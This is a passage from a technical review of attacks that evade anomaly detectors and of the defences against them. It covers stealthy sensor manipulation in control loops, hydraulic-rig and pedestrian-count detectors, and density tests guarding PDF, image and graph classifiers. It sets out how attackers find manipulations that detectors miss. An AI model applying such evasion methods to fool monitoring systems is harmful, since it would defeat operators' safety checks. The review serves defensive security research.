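$$S-\lambda\,\mathcal D+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\int_0^T P\rho_t^2\,dt,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the controller's expected cost from tracking errors and control effort, and $P$ sets the price of pushing. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on damage, so a higher value means a bolder attacker, the reverse of its role in the grid papers. As in the earlier Gaussian problem, too much weight on damage can leave the attacker with no best attack. Zhou and Hu guarantee a solution only over a limited time, and the guaranteed time gets shorter as $\lambda$ rises.

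### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack follows a schedule that the attacker writes in advance. Finding the best schedule reduces to a standard control problem, which Zhou and Hu solve with a system of differential equations. An adaptive attack adjusts the push in response to measurements as they arrive, but the sensor offset still follows a schedule. If the offset also reacted to the measurements, the attacker would be distorting the same data that guide the attack, and the method of separating estimation from control would no longer work.

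In the first experiment, a one-dimensional state drifts back towards zero by itself, and the controller tries to keep it there for half a unit of time. The estimates of damage and detectability come from 25,000 simulated runs. At higher $\lambda$, the attack pushed the true state visibly off course, while the controller's estimate barely changed. The adaptive attack did more damage than the fixed one with almost the same sensor offset, so the extra damage came from the timing of the push. At $\lambda=0.3$, both attacks did more damage than random noise or a sine wave and were harder to detect. A two-dimensional tracking task gave similar results.

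Detectability rose by orders of magnitude as $\lambda$ increased but remained small, so the trade-off in these experiments is mostly between damage and the effort of pushing. The short duration also helps the attacker. With the parameters of the first experiment, a constant push of 1 would displace the state by about 0.39 by the end, compared with a starting value of 0.5. Even if the attacker left the sensors alone, $S$ would be below 0.1, and a likelihood test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the push at most about 11% of the time. A longer run would provide more evidence, so hiding the push through the sensors would matter more.

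Zhou and Hu report the score $S$ but no alarm rates. The score favors the defender in one respect, because it assumes the defender knows the attack when testing for it. A real defender would have to estimate the attack from the same innovations, and Zhou and Hu leave experiments with a test that does this to future work.

In one experiment, the defender learns the attack after each round and adjusts the controller to it, and the attacker then designs a new attack. The adjustment recovered some of the loss, but the attacks and the controller's cost grew with every round. This defender always prepares for the previous attack, so the results may reflect that strategy more than adaptation in general. The defender also has an exact linear model of the system. Operators of industrial plants often lack one, so they rely on detectors learned from sensor data.

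## Industrial sensors: which manipulations a detector cannot see

Without an exact model of the plant, an operator can't directly calculate which false data a learned detector will miss. Chebolu and colleagues propose a score that helps find such data. For any set of sensors an attacker might control, the score is the least evidence the attacker must leave in the detector per unit of harm to a chosen prediction.

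The choice of prediction matters because a plant may use the same sensor data to detect anomalies and to predict, for example, whether a valve is failing. An attacker who wants to hide a failing valve only has to change that prediction, and can choose the least detectable manipulation that does so.

### The visibility margin

Let the vector $b$ describe a manipulation of the sensors under the attacker's control, with $b=0$ for no attack. For small $b$, the detector's residual changes by about $Jb$, where the matrix $J$ holds its derivatives. The prediction changes by about $u^Tb$, where $u$ is its gradient, signed so that an increase is harmful. If $\Omega$ is the covariance of the residual's noise, the visibility margin is

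$$\Gamma=\min_{u^Tb=1}\sqrt{(Jb)^T\,\Omega^{-1}\,(Jb)}.$$

Impact is the change in the prediction, and detectability is the change in the residual, measured in standard deviations of its noise. With $A=J^T\Omega^{-1}J$, a positive margin has a closed form, and so does the least visible manipulation that does one unit of harm:

$$\Gamma^2=\frac{1}{u^TA^{\dagger}u},\qquad b^*=\frac{A^{\dagger}u}{u^TA^{\dagger}u}.$$

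Here $A^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse wherever $A$ has one.

An example adapted from the paper shows why tests with random errors are misleading. Suppose the attacker has two controls. The residual responds fully to the first but at only 1% of that strength to the second, and the alarm sounds when the residual changes by more than 1. Random manipulations of length 10 set off the alarm 94% of the time, because nearly all of them change the first control by more than 1. An attacker who uses only the second control can make a manipulation of length 100 without setting it off. With the same detector, a prediction that depends on the first control has a margin of 1, and one that depends on the second has a margin of 0.01.

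The margin is zero when some manipulation changes the prediction without changing the residual to first order. Chebolu and colleagues then call the detector blind for that prediction and set of sensors. Unobservable false data in a power grid are the linear case. For a blind nonlinear detector, Chebolu and colleagues prove that if the rank of $J$ is constant nearby, the attacker can change the prediction along a curve of manipulations that keeps the residual exactly the same.

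A positive margin is reliable only for small attacks, because the least evidence for a harm $\Delta$ is $\Gamma\Delta$ plus an error of order $\Delta^2$. At a harm of 0.01, the least evidence found by a numerical search differed from the margin's prediction by a median of 5.1% over 40 starting states. For larger attacks, the curvature of both models and the limit on how far the attacker can alter each sensor also matter.

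The margin also depends on how much the residual changes, whereas an alarm depends on the residual's final size. Reflecting Gaussian evidence through the mean changes the residual greatly without making it larger, so the attack would look conspicuous by this measure even though a density test can't detect it. For these reasons, Chebolu and colleagues use the margin to rank possible attacks and then test them against the full detector.

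### The margin in the Gaussian case

Chebolu and colleagues don't apply the margin to Gaussian inference, but a short step beyond their paper recovers the impact-to-detectability ratio. Take a defender who infers a single variable $Y$ from evidence $Z$. Measure harm as the shift in the estimate divided by the remaining standard deviation $s$. Let the residual be $z-\mu_Z$, so that $J$ is the identity matrix and $\Omega=\Sigma_{ZZ}$. The gradient is then $u=\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}\Sigma_{ZY}/s$, and

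$$\frac{1}{\Gamma^2}=u^T\Sigma_{ZZ}\,u=\frac{\Sigma_{YZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}\Sigma_{ZY}}{s^2}=\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The last step holds because the fraction is explained variance divided by unexplained variance. The margin is squared because KL divergence is half the square of this harm, and the loss of log-density is half the square of this evidence. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 4.26 and the margin is 0.48. Since everything here is linear, the result holds for attacks of any size, provided the true evidence is at the mean.

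### A detector that catches random errors

The main test uses *Condition monitoring of hydraulic systems* (2018), a public dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The data come from a hydraulic rig whose working and cooling circuits share an oil tank. The rig repeats a 60-second load cycle while 17 channels record pressures, flows, temperatures, vibration, motor power and measures of cooling and efficiency. Over 2,205 cycles, the experimenters varied the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator, which stores oil under pressure. The cooler, for example, ranged from full efficiency to almost total failure.

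Chebolu and colleagues reduce each channel in each cycle to five summaries: its mean, standard deviation, root mean square, minimum and maximum. They train models to predict the condition of the four parts from the resulting 85 numbers. A linear model reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the conditions) of 79.1%, and a neural network reached 91.4%. The attacker can multiply a channel's whole trace by a factor and add a constant, as a compromised calibration might. Because the summaries are computed from the altered trace, the attacker can't create impossible combinations such as a maximum below the mean.

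The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions of variation in the data. It keeps the eight directions in which genuine cycles vary least and raises an alarm when a cycle departs too far from normal along them. It works well by the usual measures, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% and alarms on 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. But in an audit that paired predictions with sets of one to four channels, the detector was blind to first order on 64.7% of the pairs.

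The attacker can rescale each channel by a factor and shift it by a constant, which gives two controls per channel. Most sets had three or four channels, and therefore six or eight controls, so a detector that kept four directions or fewer was blind on at least 98.9% of pairings. With eight directions, even a four-channel set has no more controls than the detector has directions, so the blindness must come from overlap in what the directions measure. A steady channel's mean and root mean square are almost equal, so several directions probably compare a channel's summaries with one another, and shifting or rescaling the whole trace largely preserves that agreement.

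Keeping all 85 directions removed every blind pairing, but this doesn't necessarily make a better detector. A detector that keeps every direction without rescaling them measures plain distance from the average cycle and gives no extra weight to broken correlations.

The same sensors can also pose very different risks for different predictions. When an attacker controlled one temperature channel and the vibration channel, the margin was about 450 times smaller for the accumulator than for the cooler. The least visible attack changed the accumulator prediction by 0.13 standardised units and the cooler prediction by 0.0008.

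### Attacking for harm, for stealth or for both

Chebolu and colleagues compared four attacks on the same cycles, with the same sensors and size limits. The random attack picks a direction at random. The harm-only attack takes the direction that changes the prediction most steeply, and the stealth-only attack takes the direction least visible to the detector. The combined attack follows $b^*$. The table shows how often each attack turned a correct prediction into one that makes a part look healthier than it is, and how often it raised an alarm. The error rates are ranges over five ways of splitting the data, and the alarm rates are medians with ranges.

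| Attack | Falsely reassuring errors | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fewer than harm-only | 95.9% (89.3–96.5%) |
| Harm-only | Most of the four | 97.9% (94.8–98.1%) |
| Stealth-only | 5.1–7.3% | 36.5% (18.7–41.7%) |
| Combined | 11.9–16.9% | 49.2% (30.9–53.2%) |

The harm-only attack did the most damage but raised alarms in at least 94.8% of cases on every split. The combined attack caused more than twice as many errors as the stealth-only attack and raised somewhat more alarms. It also caused more errors without an alarm than the stealth-only attack on four of the five splits, mainly when the size limit was small.

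Even the stealth-only attack set off the alarm in about a third of cases, partly because Chebolu and colleagues calculated each direction once, at the average cycle, and used it on cycles where the detector responds differently. An attacker who recalculated the direction for every cycle would probably set off fewer alarms.

The size limit also limited the effect of the combined attack. Shifting a prediction by one standardised unit along $b^*$ typically required a manipulation of length 11.4, so a limit of 0.5 allows a shift of only about 0.04. When a direction has a low margin, the attacker must often alter the sensors a great deal for a small effect. Ordinary limits on the range of each sensor can therefore prevent some attacks that the detector would miss.

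### Neural detectors and substitute models

*Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) describes a common neural detector, the graph deviation network (GDN). The GDN learns which sensors behave alike, predicts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of related sensors, and scales the prediction errors by their usual spread. It raises an alarm when the largest scaled error exceeds a threshold.

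Chebolu and colleagues audited a GDN and TranAD, a transformer-based detector, on the hydraulic data. Neither had an exactly blind direction. Their residuals contain errors for every channel throughout a cycle, so they have far more numbers than the attacker has controls. But the margins ranged from 0.0029 to 1,138 for the GDN and from 0.010 to 3,112 for TranAD. Of 128 pairings of a prediction with a set of channels, the combined attack found 24 to 34 vulnerable for the GDN and 24 to 39 for TranAD, depending on the split. The stealth-only attack, which has figures for only one split, found 12 for the GDN and 19 for TranAD.

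Pairings with lower margins tended to have more undetected failures, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.68. The relationship may be loose partly because the margin adds up errors over the whole cycle, while the alarm responds only to the largest error. An attacker can therefore spread many small errors across a cycle without triggering the alarm.

Chebolu and colleagues also tested grey-box attacks on the rig, which attackers design using substitute models. The white-box attack caused a median harm of 0.155 standardised units. Attacks designed on substitutes with the same architecture caused between 37% and 100% of that harm, even though some of the substitutes were trained on only a tenth of the data. Attacks designed on a different architecture caused 57% of it. Errors in the substitute prediction model reduced the harm, while errors in the substitute detector made the attack easier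 to detect.

The added visibility was tiny, but Chebolu and colleagues report it only as a first-order change in the residual and give no alarm rate for it. White-box attacks along $b^*$ also barely change the residual to first order, yet they raised alarms about half the time.

Xaviar and Ardakanian tested a more restricted attacker, who can't alter the target sensor and can alter only a few others. The attacker knows which sensors the detector links and uses a substitute model to find the ones that most influence the target. On data from a water treatment plant, a water distribution testbed and an air-quality network, the attack reduced the accuracy of two graph-based detectors by 31% to 39% on average. These figures include both false alarms the attacker deliberately caused and real anomalies the attacker hid, so they measure how easily other sensors can sway a detector but not how often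 an attack goes unnoticed.

### Which sensors to audit first

An operator who can't verify every sensor could start with the sets that have the lowest margins. Chebolu and colleagues tested this on 680 cases from the hydraulic rig, each a combination of a set of sensors, a prediction and a cycle. A numerical search had found an undetected, falsely reassuring attack in 94 of them. The table gives the median number of these 94 cases that each ordering finds within a given number of checks.

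| Order of checks | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Steepest prediction first | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Lowest margin first | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Checking cases in order of margin found four failures in the first ten checks, while checking in random order found none. The random result is a little unlucky, because 94 of the 680 cases are failures, so ten random checks should find 1.4 on average. Ordering by margin does have an advantage over random order, but it is smaller than the first column suggests.

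Ranking by the steepness of the prediction alone, which ignores the detector, worked as well as ranking by the margin. The two rankings would be identical if the detector responded equally to every manipulation. They probably agree here partly because the search allowed only small manipulations, which can do much harm only if the prediction is steep. Unlike steepness, the margin also gives the operator the direction in which the detector is weak.

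The margin is a poor guide to the harm from any one attack. Across all cycles and attacks on the rig, its rank correlation with harm was only −0.075. Calculating a margin takes about 85 microseconds, roughly a seventieth of the time for one attack search, but an operator could run the attack search on all 680 cases in under a minute, so ranking by margin saves little time here. The ranking is more useful when each check means inspecting a physical sensor, or when there are too many sets of sensors to search.

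### Adding an independent check

An operator can raise the margin by adding a measurement that the attacker can't alter. An independent measurement of this kind adds a positive semidefinite matrix to $A$, so every manipulation leaves at least as much evidence as before, and the margin can't fall.

In the Gaussian case with correlation 0.9, moving the evidence by 0.97 standard deviations shifts the estimate by twice the standard deviation that remains after seeing the evidence. Suppose the defender computes the estimate as before but also compares the evidence with a second, secure reading whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. This raises the attack's Mahalanobis length from 0.97 to 2.17. A test designed for that shift, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would then detect the attack 70% of the time instead of 25%.

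Chebolu and colleagues tried this remedy on Indian crop data from the research institute ICRISAT. Their model predicts yield from rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, nitrogen fertiliser and acreage. These five sources form 31 possible sets, and a linear detector could not detect harmful manipulation of six of them. Checking fertiliser directly reduced the six to two, and checking acreage as well reduced them to zero. Elsewhere they report that the acreage check alone removes all six. If so, an operator who can add only one check should choose acreage.

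*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to control loops. The attacker knows the system's dynamics, the controller and the alarm threshold, and the defender builds a separate model from secure sensors whose noise stays within known bounds.

### A conservation law for pedestrians

Where extra sensors are too expensive, a physical law can partly replace them. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that people don't appear or vanish at street junctions, except through places such as building entrances, stations and car parks. It studies six years of hourly pedestrian counts from Melbourne, where 58 usable counters cover only 1.18% of the walkable street segments in its map.

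Their model estimates the flow on every segment, predicts each counter's next reading, and corrects the estimate when the reading arrives. The alarm depends on the score

$$\|y-\hat y\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}+\lambda\|r\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the counts $y$ and the predictions $\hat y$. In the second, $r$ is the difference between the numbers of people entering and leaving each junction, after an allowance for entrances and exits. The model has to keep that allowance small, because a large one could cancel any imbalance. The conservation law has weight $\lambda$.

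The white-box attacker tries to distort the estimated flows as much as possible without triggering an alarm. With one compromised counter, the worst attack the search found misplaced 9.4% of the pedestrian traffic when the detector ignored the law and 4.3% when the detector used it, a 54% reduction. With 20 compromised counters, about a third of the total, using the law lowered this share from 62.8% to about 51%, a 19% reduction. The paper calls this proportional reduction the attack margin. The law adds no new measurement, so an attacker who controls enough counters can invent a flow that nearly satisfies it, much as false grid readings can satisfy the power-flow equations.

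The law limits damage much less when the map is wrong. With five compromised counters, it reduced the worst-case damage by 39%, but only by 9% when Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues replaced the street network with links between nearby places. The detector still caught simple attacks almost as well with those links. Using the law raised the average error of the predicted counts by only 1.5%.

Including the law in the model also sped up detection. When false counts at five counters were consistent with one another, the median delay was 31 hours with the law, 95 hours without it, and 93 hours for the best rival detector. All the detectors had the same false-alarm rate.

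The worst-case figures are less certain. The attacks behind them are supposed to stay below the alarm threshold throughout, yet in the detection tests the full detector caught the optimised attack after a median of 64 hours. The search shrinks the false counts whenever the score is too high, but the new score may still be above the threshold. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from attacks that would have raised an alarm, and a better search might find undetected attacks that do more damage.

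Conformal calibration sets the threshold at a high quantile of the scores from a period without attacks. If later genuine scores are exchangeable with those scores, meaning that their order carries no information, the false-alarm rate can't exceed the chosen level. Pedestrian traffic changes with the seasons, which breaks this assumption, and the actual rate was 2.4% against a target of 1%. An adaptive version that adjusts the threshold after every hour had a rate of 1.1%. It controls the long-run rate but not the rate in any particular hour, and neither version guarantees that an attack will be detected.

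The adaptive threshold may also help a patient attacker. After an alarm, the method makes the next one less likely, whether that alarm was false or real. When the pandemic emptied Melbourne's streets, the detector flagged 42% of the hours in the first month but had adjusted to the new pattern after 19 days. If the operator didn't act on the early alarms, the detector could adjust in the same way to an attack that lasted several weeks.

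## Classifiers of files, images and graphs protected by density tests

A program that screens files or images can test whether an input resembles its training data, though it has no conservation law to check the input against. An attacker can craft inputs that pass this test. One early attack made its inputs resemble genuine data before there was any such test to evade, because the resemblance made a working attack easier to find.

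### A density term that helps the attacker

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counts how often about 100 keywords occur in a file's structure and turns the counts $x$ into a score $g(x)$, which is positive for files it considers malicious. The attacker starts from a malicious file $x_0$ and solves

$$\min_x\; \hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max},$$

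where $\hat g$ is the score or the attacker's estimate of it, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are legitimate files. The sum is a kernel density estimate. The function $k$ puts a bump on each legitimate file, and the estimate is high where many bumps overlap. The bandwidth $h$ sets their width. In the PDF tests, a bump fell to 37% of its height ten keywords away from its file and to 5% thirty keywords away.

The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, because removing an object tends to corrupt the file. The detectors had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A linear support vector machine scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts. Without the density term, it missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. The attack mostly added the same heavily weighted keyword repeatedly. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was somewhat harder to fool, and neural networks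 were much harder.

The density term made the attack on the linear detector less successful, but it significantly improved a white-box attacker's results against the curved detector. The gain was larger against neural networks, where the term also helped a grey-box attacker who had trained a substitute on only 100 files.

Plausibility can help even a white-box attacker, because the classifier's score is unreliable where there was no training data. An attacker who only follows the falling score can end up in an empty region where the score stops falling but the file still counts as malicious. The neural networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so for many files the search could not start. The density term steered the search towards legitimate files, where the score eventually falls. A linear classifier's score falls at the same rate everywhere, so the term only diverted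 the attack from the shortest route.

An attack with the density term has to change the input more. In a test on handwritten digits, the attack altered a 3 so that a detector would read it as a 7. Without the density term, the resulting image barely resembled a 7. With it, the score fell more slowly, but the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, point out that the term can also mislead the attacker. Some regions that contain no files are still classified as legitimate, and an attacker drawn towards real files may miss them. This matters most when the limit on changes is strict. They also found that the term gave no significant gain to a grey-box attacker facing the curved detector.

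Their proposed defence is to remove these blind spots by training the classifier to enclose the legitimate files tightly. An attacker then has to imitate a legitimate file, which may be impossible if the file must still carry working malicious code. The tighter boundary probably also causes more false alarms. A density test applies the same idea separately, rejecting inputs from sparse regions whatever label the classifier gives them.

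### Density tests on images

A defender can measure the density of an image's pixels or of its features, the numbers that a neural network computes from the image on the way to a label. The best-known test on features comes from Lee and colleagues (2018). As *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes it, the defender fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The score of an image with features $f(x)$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

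$$M(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

A density test works well against an attacker who ignores it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a Mahalanobis test with a 5% false-alarm rate caught 98% of conventionally attacked images. A test that flagged low classifier confidence caught none, because the conventional attack makes the classifier confidently wrong.

Detectors can fail when the attacker takes them into account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detectors by designing attacks for each one.

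Nine years later, simple detectors still fail in this way. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors directly, using images from CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger pictures of animals and vehicles). The attack had to move each image into a chosen wrong class and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. One of the detectors was a simplified Mahalanobis test that ignored correlations. All the detectors had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

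| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10: attacked images accepted | SVHN: attacked images accepted | STL-10: attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis test | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Confidence test | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Trained verifier, limit on total change | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier is Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own proposal. It starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to recover the true labels of images altered to fool both models at once. It flags an image when it assigns low probability to the classifier's label. This makes it a second, more robust classifier rather than a density test. Without this training, it was as easy to evade as the other detectors. In one comparison, it then accepted 99.8% of attacked images, compared with 53.8% with the training.

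The verifier was also trained on attacks steered towards the usual internal activations of the target class, so that it would learn from more plausible examples. This made it more accurate on clean images but worse at detecting attacks. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 57.2% of attacked images, compared with 51.1% when trained without the steering.

The attack in the last row of the table limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) to 3, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. The verifier never trained on this kind of attack, which may explain why it failed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But the limit also allows larger changes per pixel in small images. Changing every pixel value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 gives a total length of only 1.7, while the same change to a 96-by-96 image, the original size of STL-10 pictures, gives 5.2. The attack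 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was therefore larger than the ones the verifier had trained on, and the attack on STL-10 was probably smaller.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* found that its attack, which changes an image heavily while the classifier keeps the original label, could evade more than one version of the Mahalanobis test. When aimed at two layers of the network at once, it evaded the Mahalanobis detectors on both, whether the classes shared a covariance or each had its own. One of the per-class detectors had seemed to resist only because its threshold was set on the data used to fit it, and its false-alarm rate on new data was 77%. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the Mahalanobis test caught only 43–50% of the attacked images even when the attacker did not try to evade it.

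Penalizing detectability too heavily made the attack less successful. Its success rate fell to 77% at a penalty weight of 0.05 and to 11% at a weight of 1. These heavier penalties had no benefit for the attacker, because a weight of 0.001 had already cut detection to zero.

### High density is not the same as normal

The Mahalanobis test did worse in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiments than the acceptance rates suggest. They also report its AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The test's AUC was 0.6% on CIFAR-10, 16% on SVHN and 12% on STL-10, so it usually rated attacked images as more normal than genuine ones.

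A density test can't flag this, because it treats the most probable input as the least suspicious. With many variables, that is a mistake. For 100 independent standard normal variables, the squared distance from the mean is the sum of their squares, which averages 100. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags anything above 124.

This limit allows any single value to lie far from its mean. If the other 99 values are genuine and contribute their average total of 99, the attacker can move the last value 5 standard deviations from its mean, which adds 25. Fewer than one in a million genuine values lie that far out, yet the test has only about a 47% chance of flagging the input. An attacker who controls all 100 values can set 99 of them to zero and move the last one 11 standard deviations from its mean.

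The test also misses inputs that are unusually close to the centre. The all-zero input has the highest density, about $5\times10^{21}$ times that of an input at squared distance 100. But 90% of genuine inputs have squared distances between 78 and 124, and practically none lie near zero, because density is probability per unit of volume and there is very little volume near the centre. If an attacker halved every value of a typical genuine input, its squared distance would fall to about 25. A genuine input has a less than one in ten trillion chance of being that close to the centre, but a density test would rate the altered input as more normal than almost all genuine ones.

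In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found the same problem in models that learn a density for whole images. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN, which were not in its training data, than to CIFAR-10 images. It needed about 3.5 bits per pixel value to encode CIFAR-10 images and only about 2.4 for house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference exceeds 3,000 bits. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing.

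Their explanation, which resembles the example with halved values, is that house-number images have a similar average to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie nearer the centre of the distribution the model has learned. Reducing an image's contrast also raised its density. An attacker could therefore make some images look more normal to a density test by making them greyer.

In a second paper from 2019, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick and colleagues propose checking whether the density is *typical* instead of high. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test raises an alarm when

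$$\left|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-H\right|>\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over inputs drawn from it. For a single input with 100 normal variables, this is a two-sided limit on squared distance. The all-zero input and the halved input would both fail. Larger batches make the test sharper, because the average of a genuine batch lies closer to $H$.

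A typicality test still reduces each input to one number, and an attacker can design an input that gives the number they want. For example, an input with 99 values at zero and one value 10 standard deviations away has a squared distance from the mean of 100, exactly the average for genuine inputs. The reflected attack on Gaussian evidence also passes the test, because it leaves the density unchanged.

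A defender could instead flag any input with a value more than about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. This test also has a 5% false-alarm rate, and it would catch both inputs with a single extreme value. But if an attacker shifted all 100 values by half a standard deviation, it would flag only about 14% of inputs, while the density test would flag about half. Each test detects the changes that affect its own statistic, so the defender has to decide in advance which changes matter.

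### A perfect density model is not enough

A better model of the data would not solve this. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the exact density does not settle which inputs are anomalous, because density depends on how the defender represents the data. If an invertible function $T$ turns $x$ into $y$, the densities are related by

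$$p_Y(y)=\frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det J_T(x)\right|},$$

where the determinant of the Jacobian $J_T$ measures how much $T$ stretches volume around $x$. The data contain the same information in either form, but stretching lowers the density in some places more than in others and can change which inputs have the lowest density.

Suppose the logarithm of a price is standard normal, so the median price is 1. A price of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, is two standard deviations below the mean on the logarithmic scale, and a density test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags it. On the ordinary scale, its density equals that of the median price, so no density test on that scale can flag one without the other, even though both models describe the same prices perfectly.

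A change of representation alters the ranking of inputs by density only if it stretches some regions more than others. Changing units from dollars to thousands of dollars preserves the ranking because it multiplies every density by the same factor. At the extreme, some change of representation makes the density uniform, and then neither a density test nor a typicality test can distinguish any input from any other.

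A neural network's features are one such representation, although the network also discards information. This helps explain why a test on features can catch attacks that leave the pixels looking ordinary. It also means that what the defender counts as "normal" depends on features the network learned for another purpose, usually classification. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection needs some further assumption about which differences matter.

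A defender can keep the test's result from depending on how the data are represented by modeling the attack as well as normal data. A likelihood-ratio test, like the one in the power-grid examples, divides an input's density under one model by its density under the other. Changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio. However, the defender needs a density for attacked data, which is hard to obtain when the attacker can adapt.

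### A trade-off in graph models

Image detectors that measure distance in feature space have done little to stop adaptive attackers. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for models of graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. A graph foundation model is trained once and then applied to graphs from many fields, so it first converts every graph into a common internal representation. The attacks are meant to make the model misclassify nodes, for example so that it assigns papers to the wrong subject. A success of 0.37 means that the attack removes 37% of the model's correct predictions.

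The defender fits a Gaussian to clean representations and measures the Mahalanobis distance of new ones from it. For two models, GraphAny and GFT, this distance separated attacked from clean representations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test caught essentially all the attacks.

An adaptive attacker then added a penalty for leaving the region of clean data. Kumar and Mishra made the test two-sided to catch attacks that became too typical. The table shows the results for different penalty weights, averaged over two runs.

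| Model | Weight on the penalty | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| GraphAny | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| GraphAny | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| GraphAny | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| GraphAny | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GFT | 0 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GFT | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| GFT | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| GFT | 1 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| GFT | 5 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

On GraphAny, the attacker brought detection close to chance only by giving up about two-thirds of the damage. Judging by the model's clean accuracy of 79%, the full attack would leave it right about 50% of the time, and the hidden attack about 70%. Larger penalties made the attack both weaker and easier to detect, because they pushed the representations into the too-typical region. Only the first two settings, with weights of 0 and 0.005, are therefore on the measured Pareto front. They are far apart, and a weight between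 them might have given a moderately strong attack with moderate detection.

GFT's results are less clear. The AUC never fell below 0.87, and Kumar and Mishra conclude that no penalty both kept the attack strong and hid it. But the smallest penalty raised attack success from 0.48 to 0.58 while lowering the AUC. A penalty can't improve the best possible attack, so the search without a penalty had probably stopped at a poor solution. The penalty may have helped in the same way the density term did against the neural networks that screened PDF files.

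A test with an AUC of 0.87 can also miss many attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked inputs were both normally distributed with equal spread, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 48% of the attacks. The table gives no detection rates, so it does not show how many attacks the test would miss.

The adaptive attacker could also be stronger. The penalty pushes attacked inputs as close as possible to the centre of the clean data, but a two-sided test also flags inputs that are unusually close. An attacker who knew the test would aim for a typical distance instead. The AUC for GFT stayed at 0.87 to 0.88 as the penalty grew from 0.05 to 5, and the AUC for GraphAny rose as its penalty grew beyond 0.005, as one would expect if the attacker were overshooting. Until someone tests an attacker who aims for a typical distance, the results give only an upper limit on how well the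 defence holds.

Another caveat is that the attack on GFT changes the model's internal representation directly, which someone who can only submit data couldn't do. The figure of 0.37 for GraphAny seems to come from the same kind of attack. Editing GraphAny's input features did far more damage, removing up to 98% of correct predictions, but the trade-off in the table does not cover those edits. An attacker who can only edit inputs has less control over the representation and might find it harder to stay typical.

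### Why the test worked on some models and not others

The same defence was much weaker on a third model, ZeroG, which represents nodes by embeddings of their text. The test had an AUC of 0.66 and caught only 8% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Kumar and Mishra attribute this to the higher effective dimension of ZeroG's representation, which is roughly the number of directions in which clean data vary substantially. The effective dimension is 73 for ZeroG, compared with 5 for GraphAny and 3 for GFT.

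As the 100-variable example suggests, a shift is harder to detect when there are more variables, because squared distance adds up the ordinary variation in every direction. If the variables are independent and normal, a density test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects a shift of 4 standard deviations about 90% of the time with 5 variables, but only about 35% of the time with 73.

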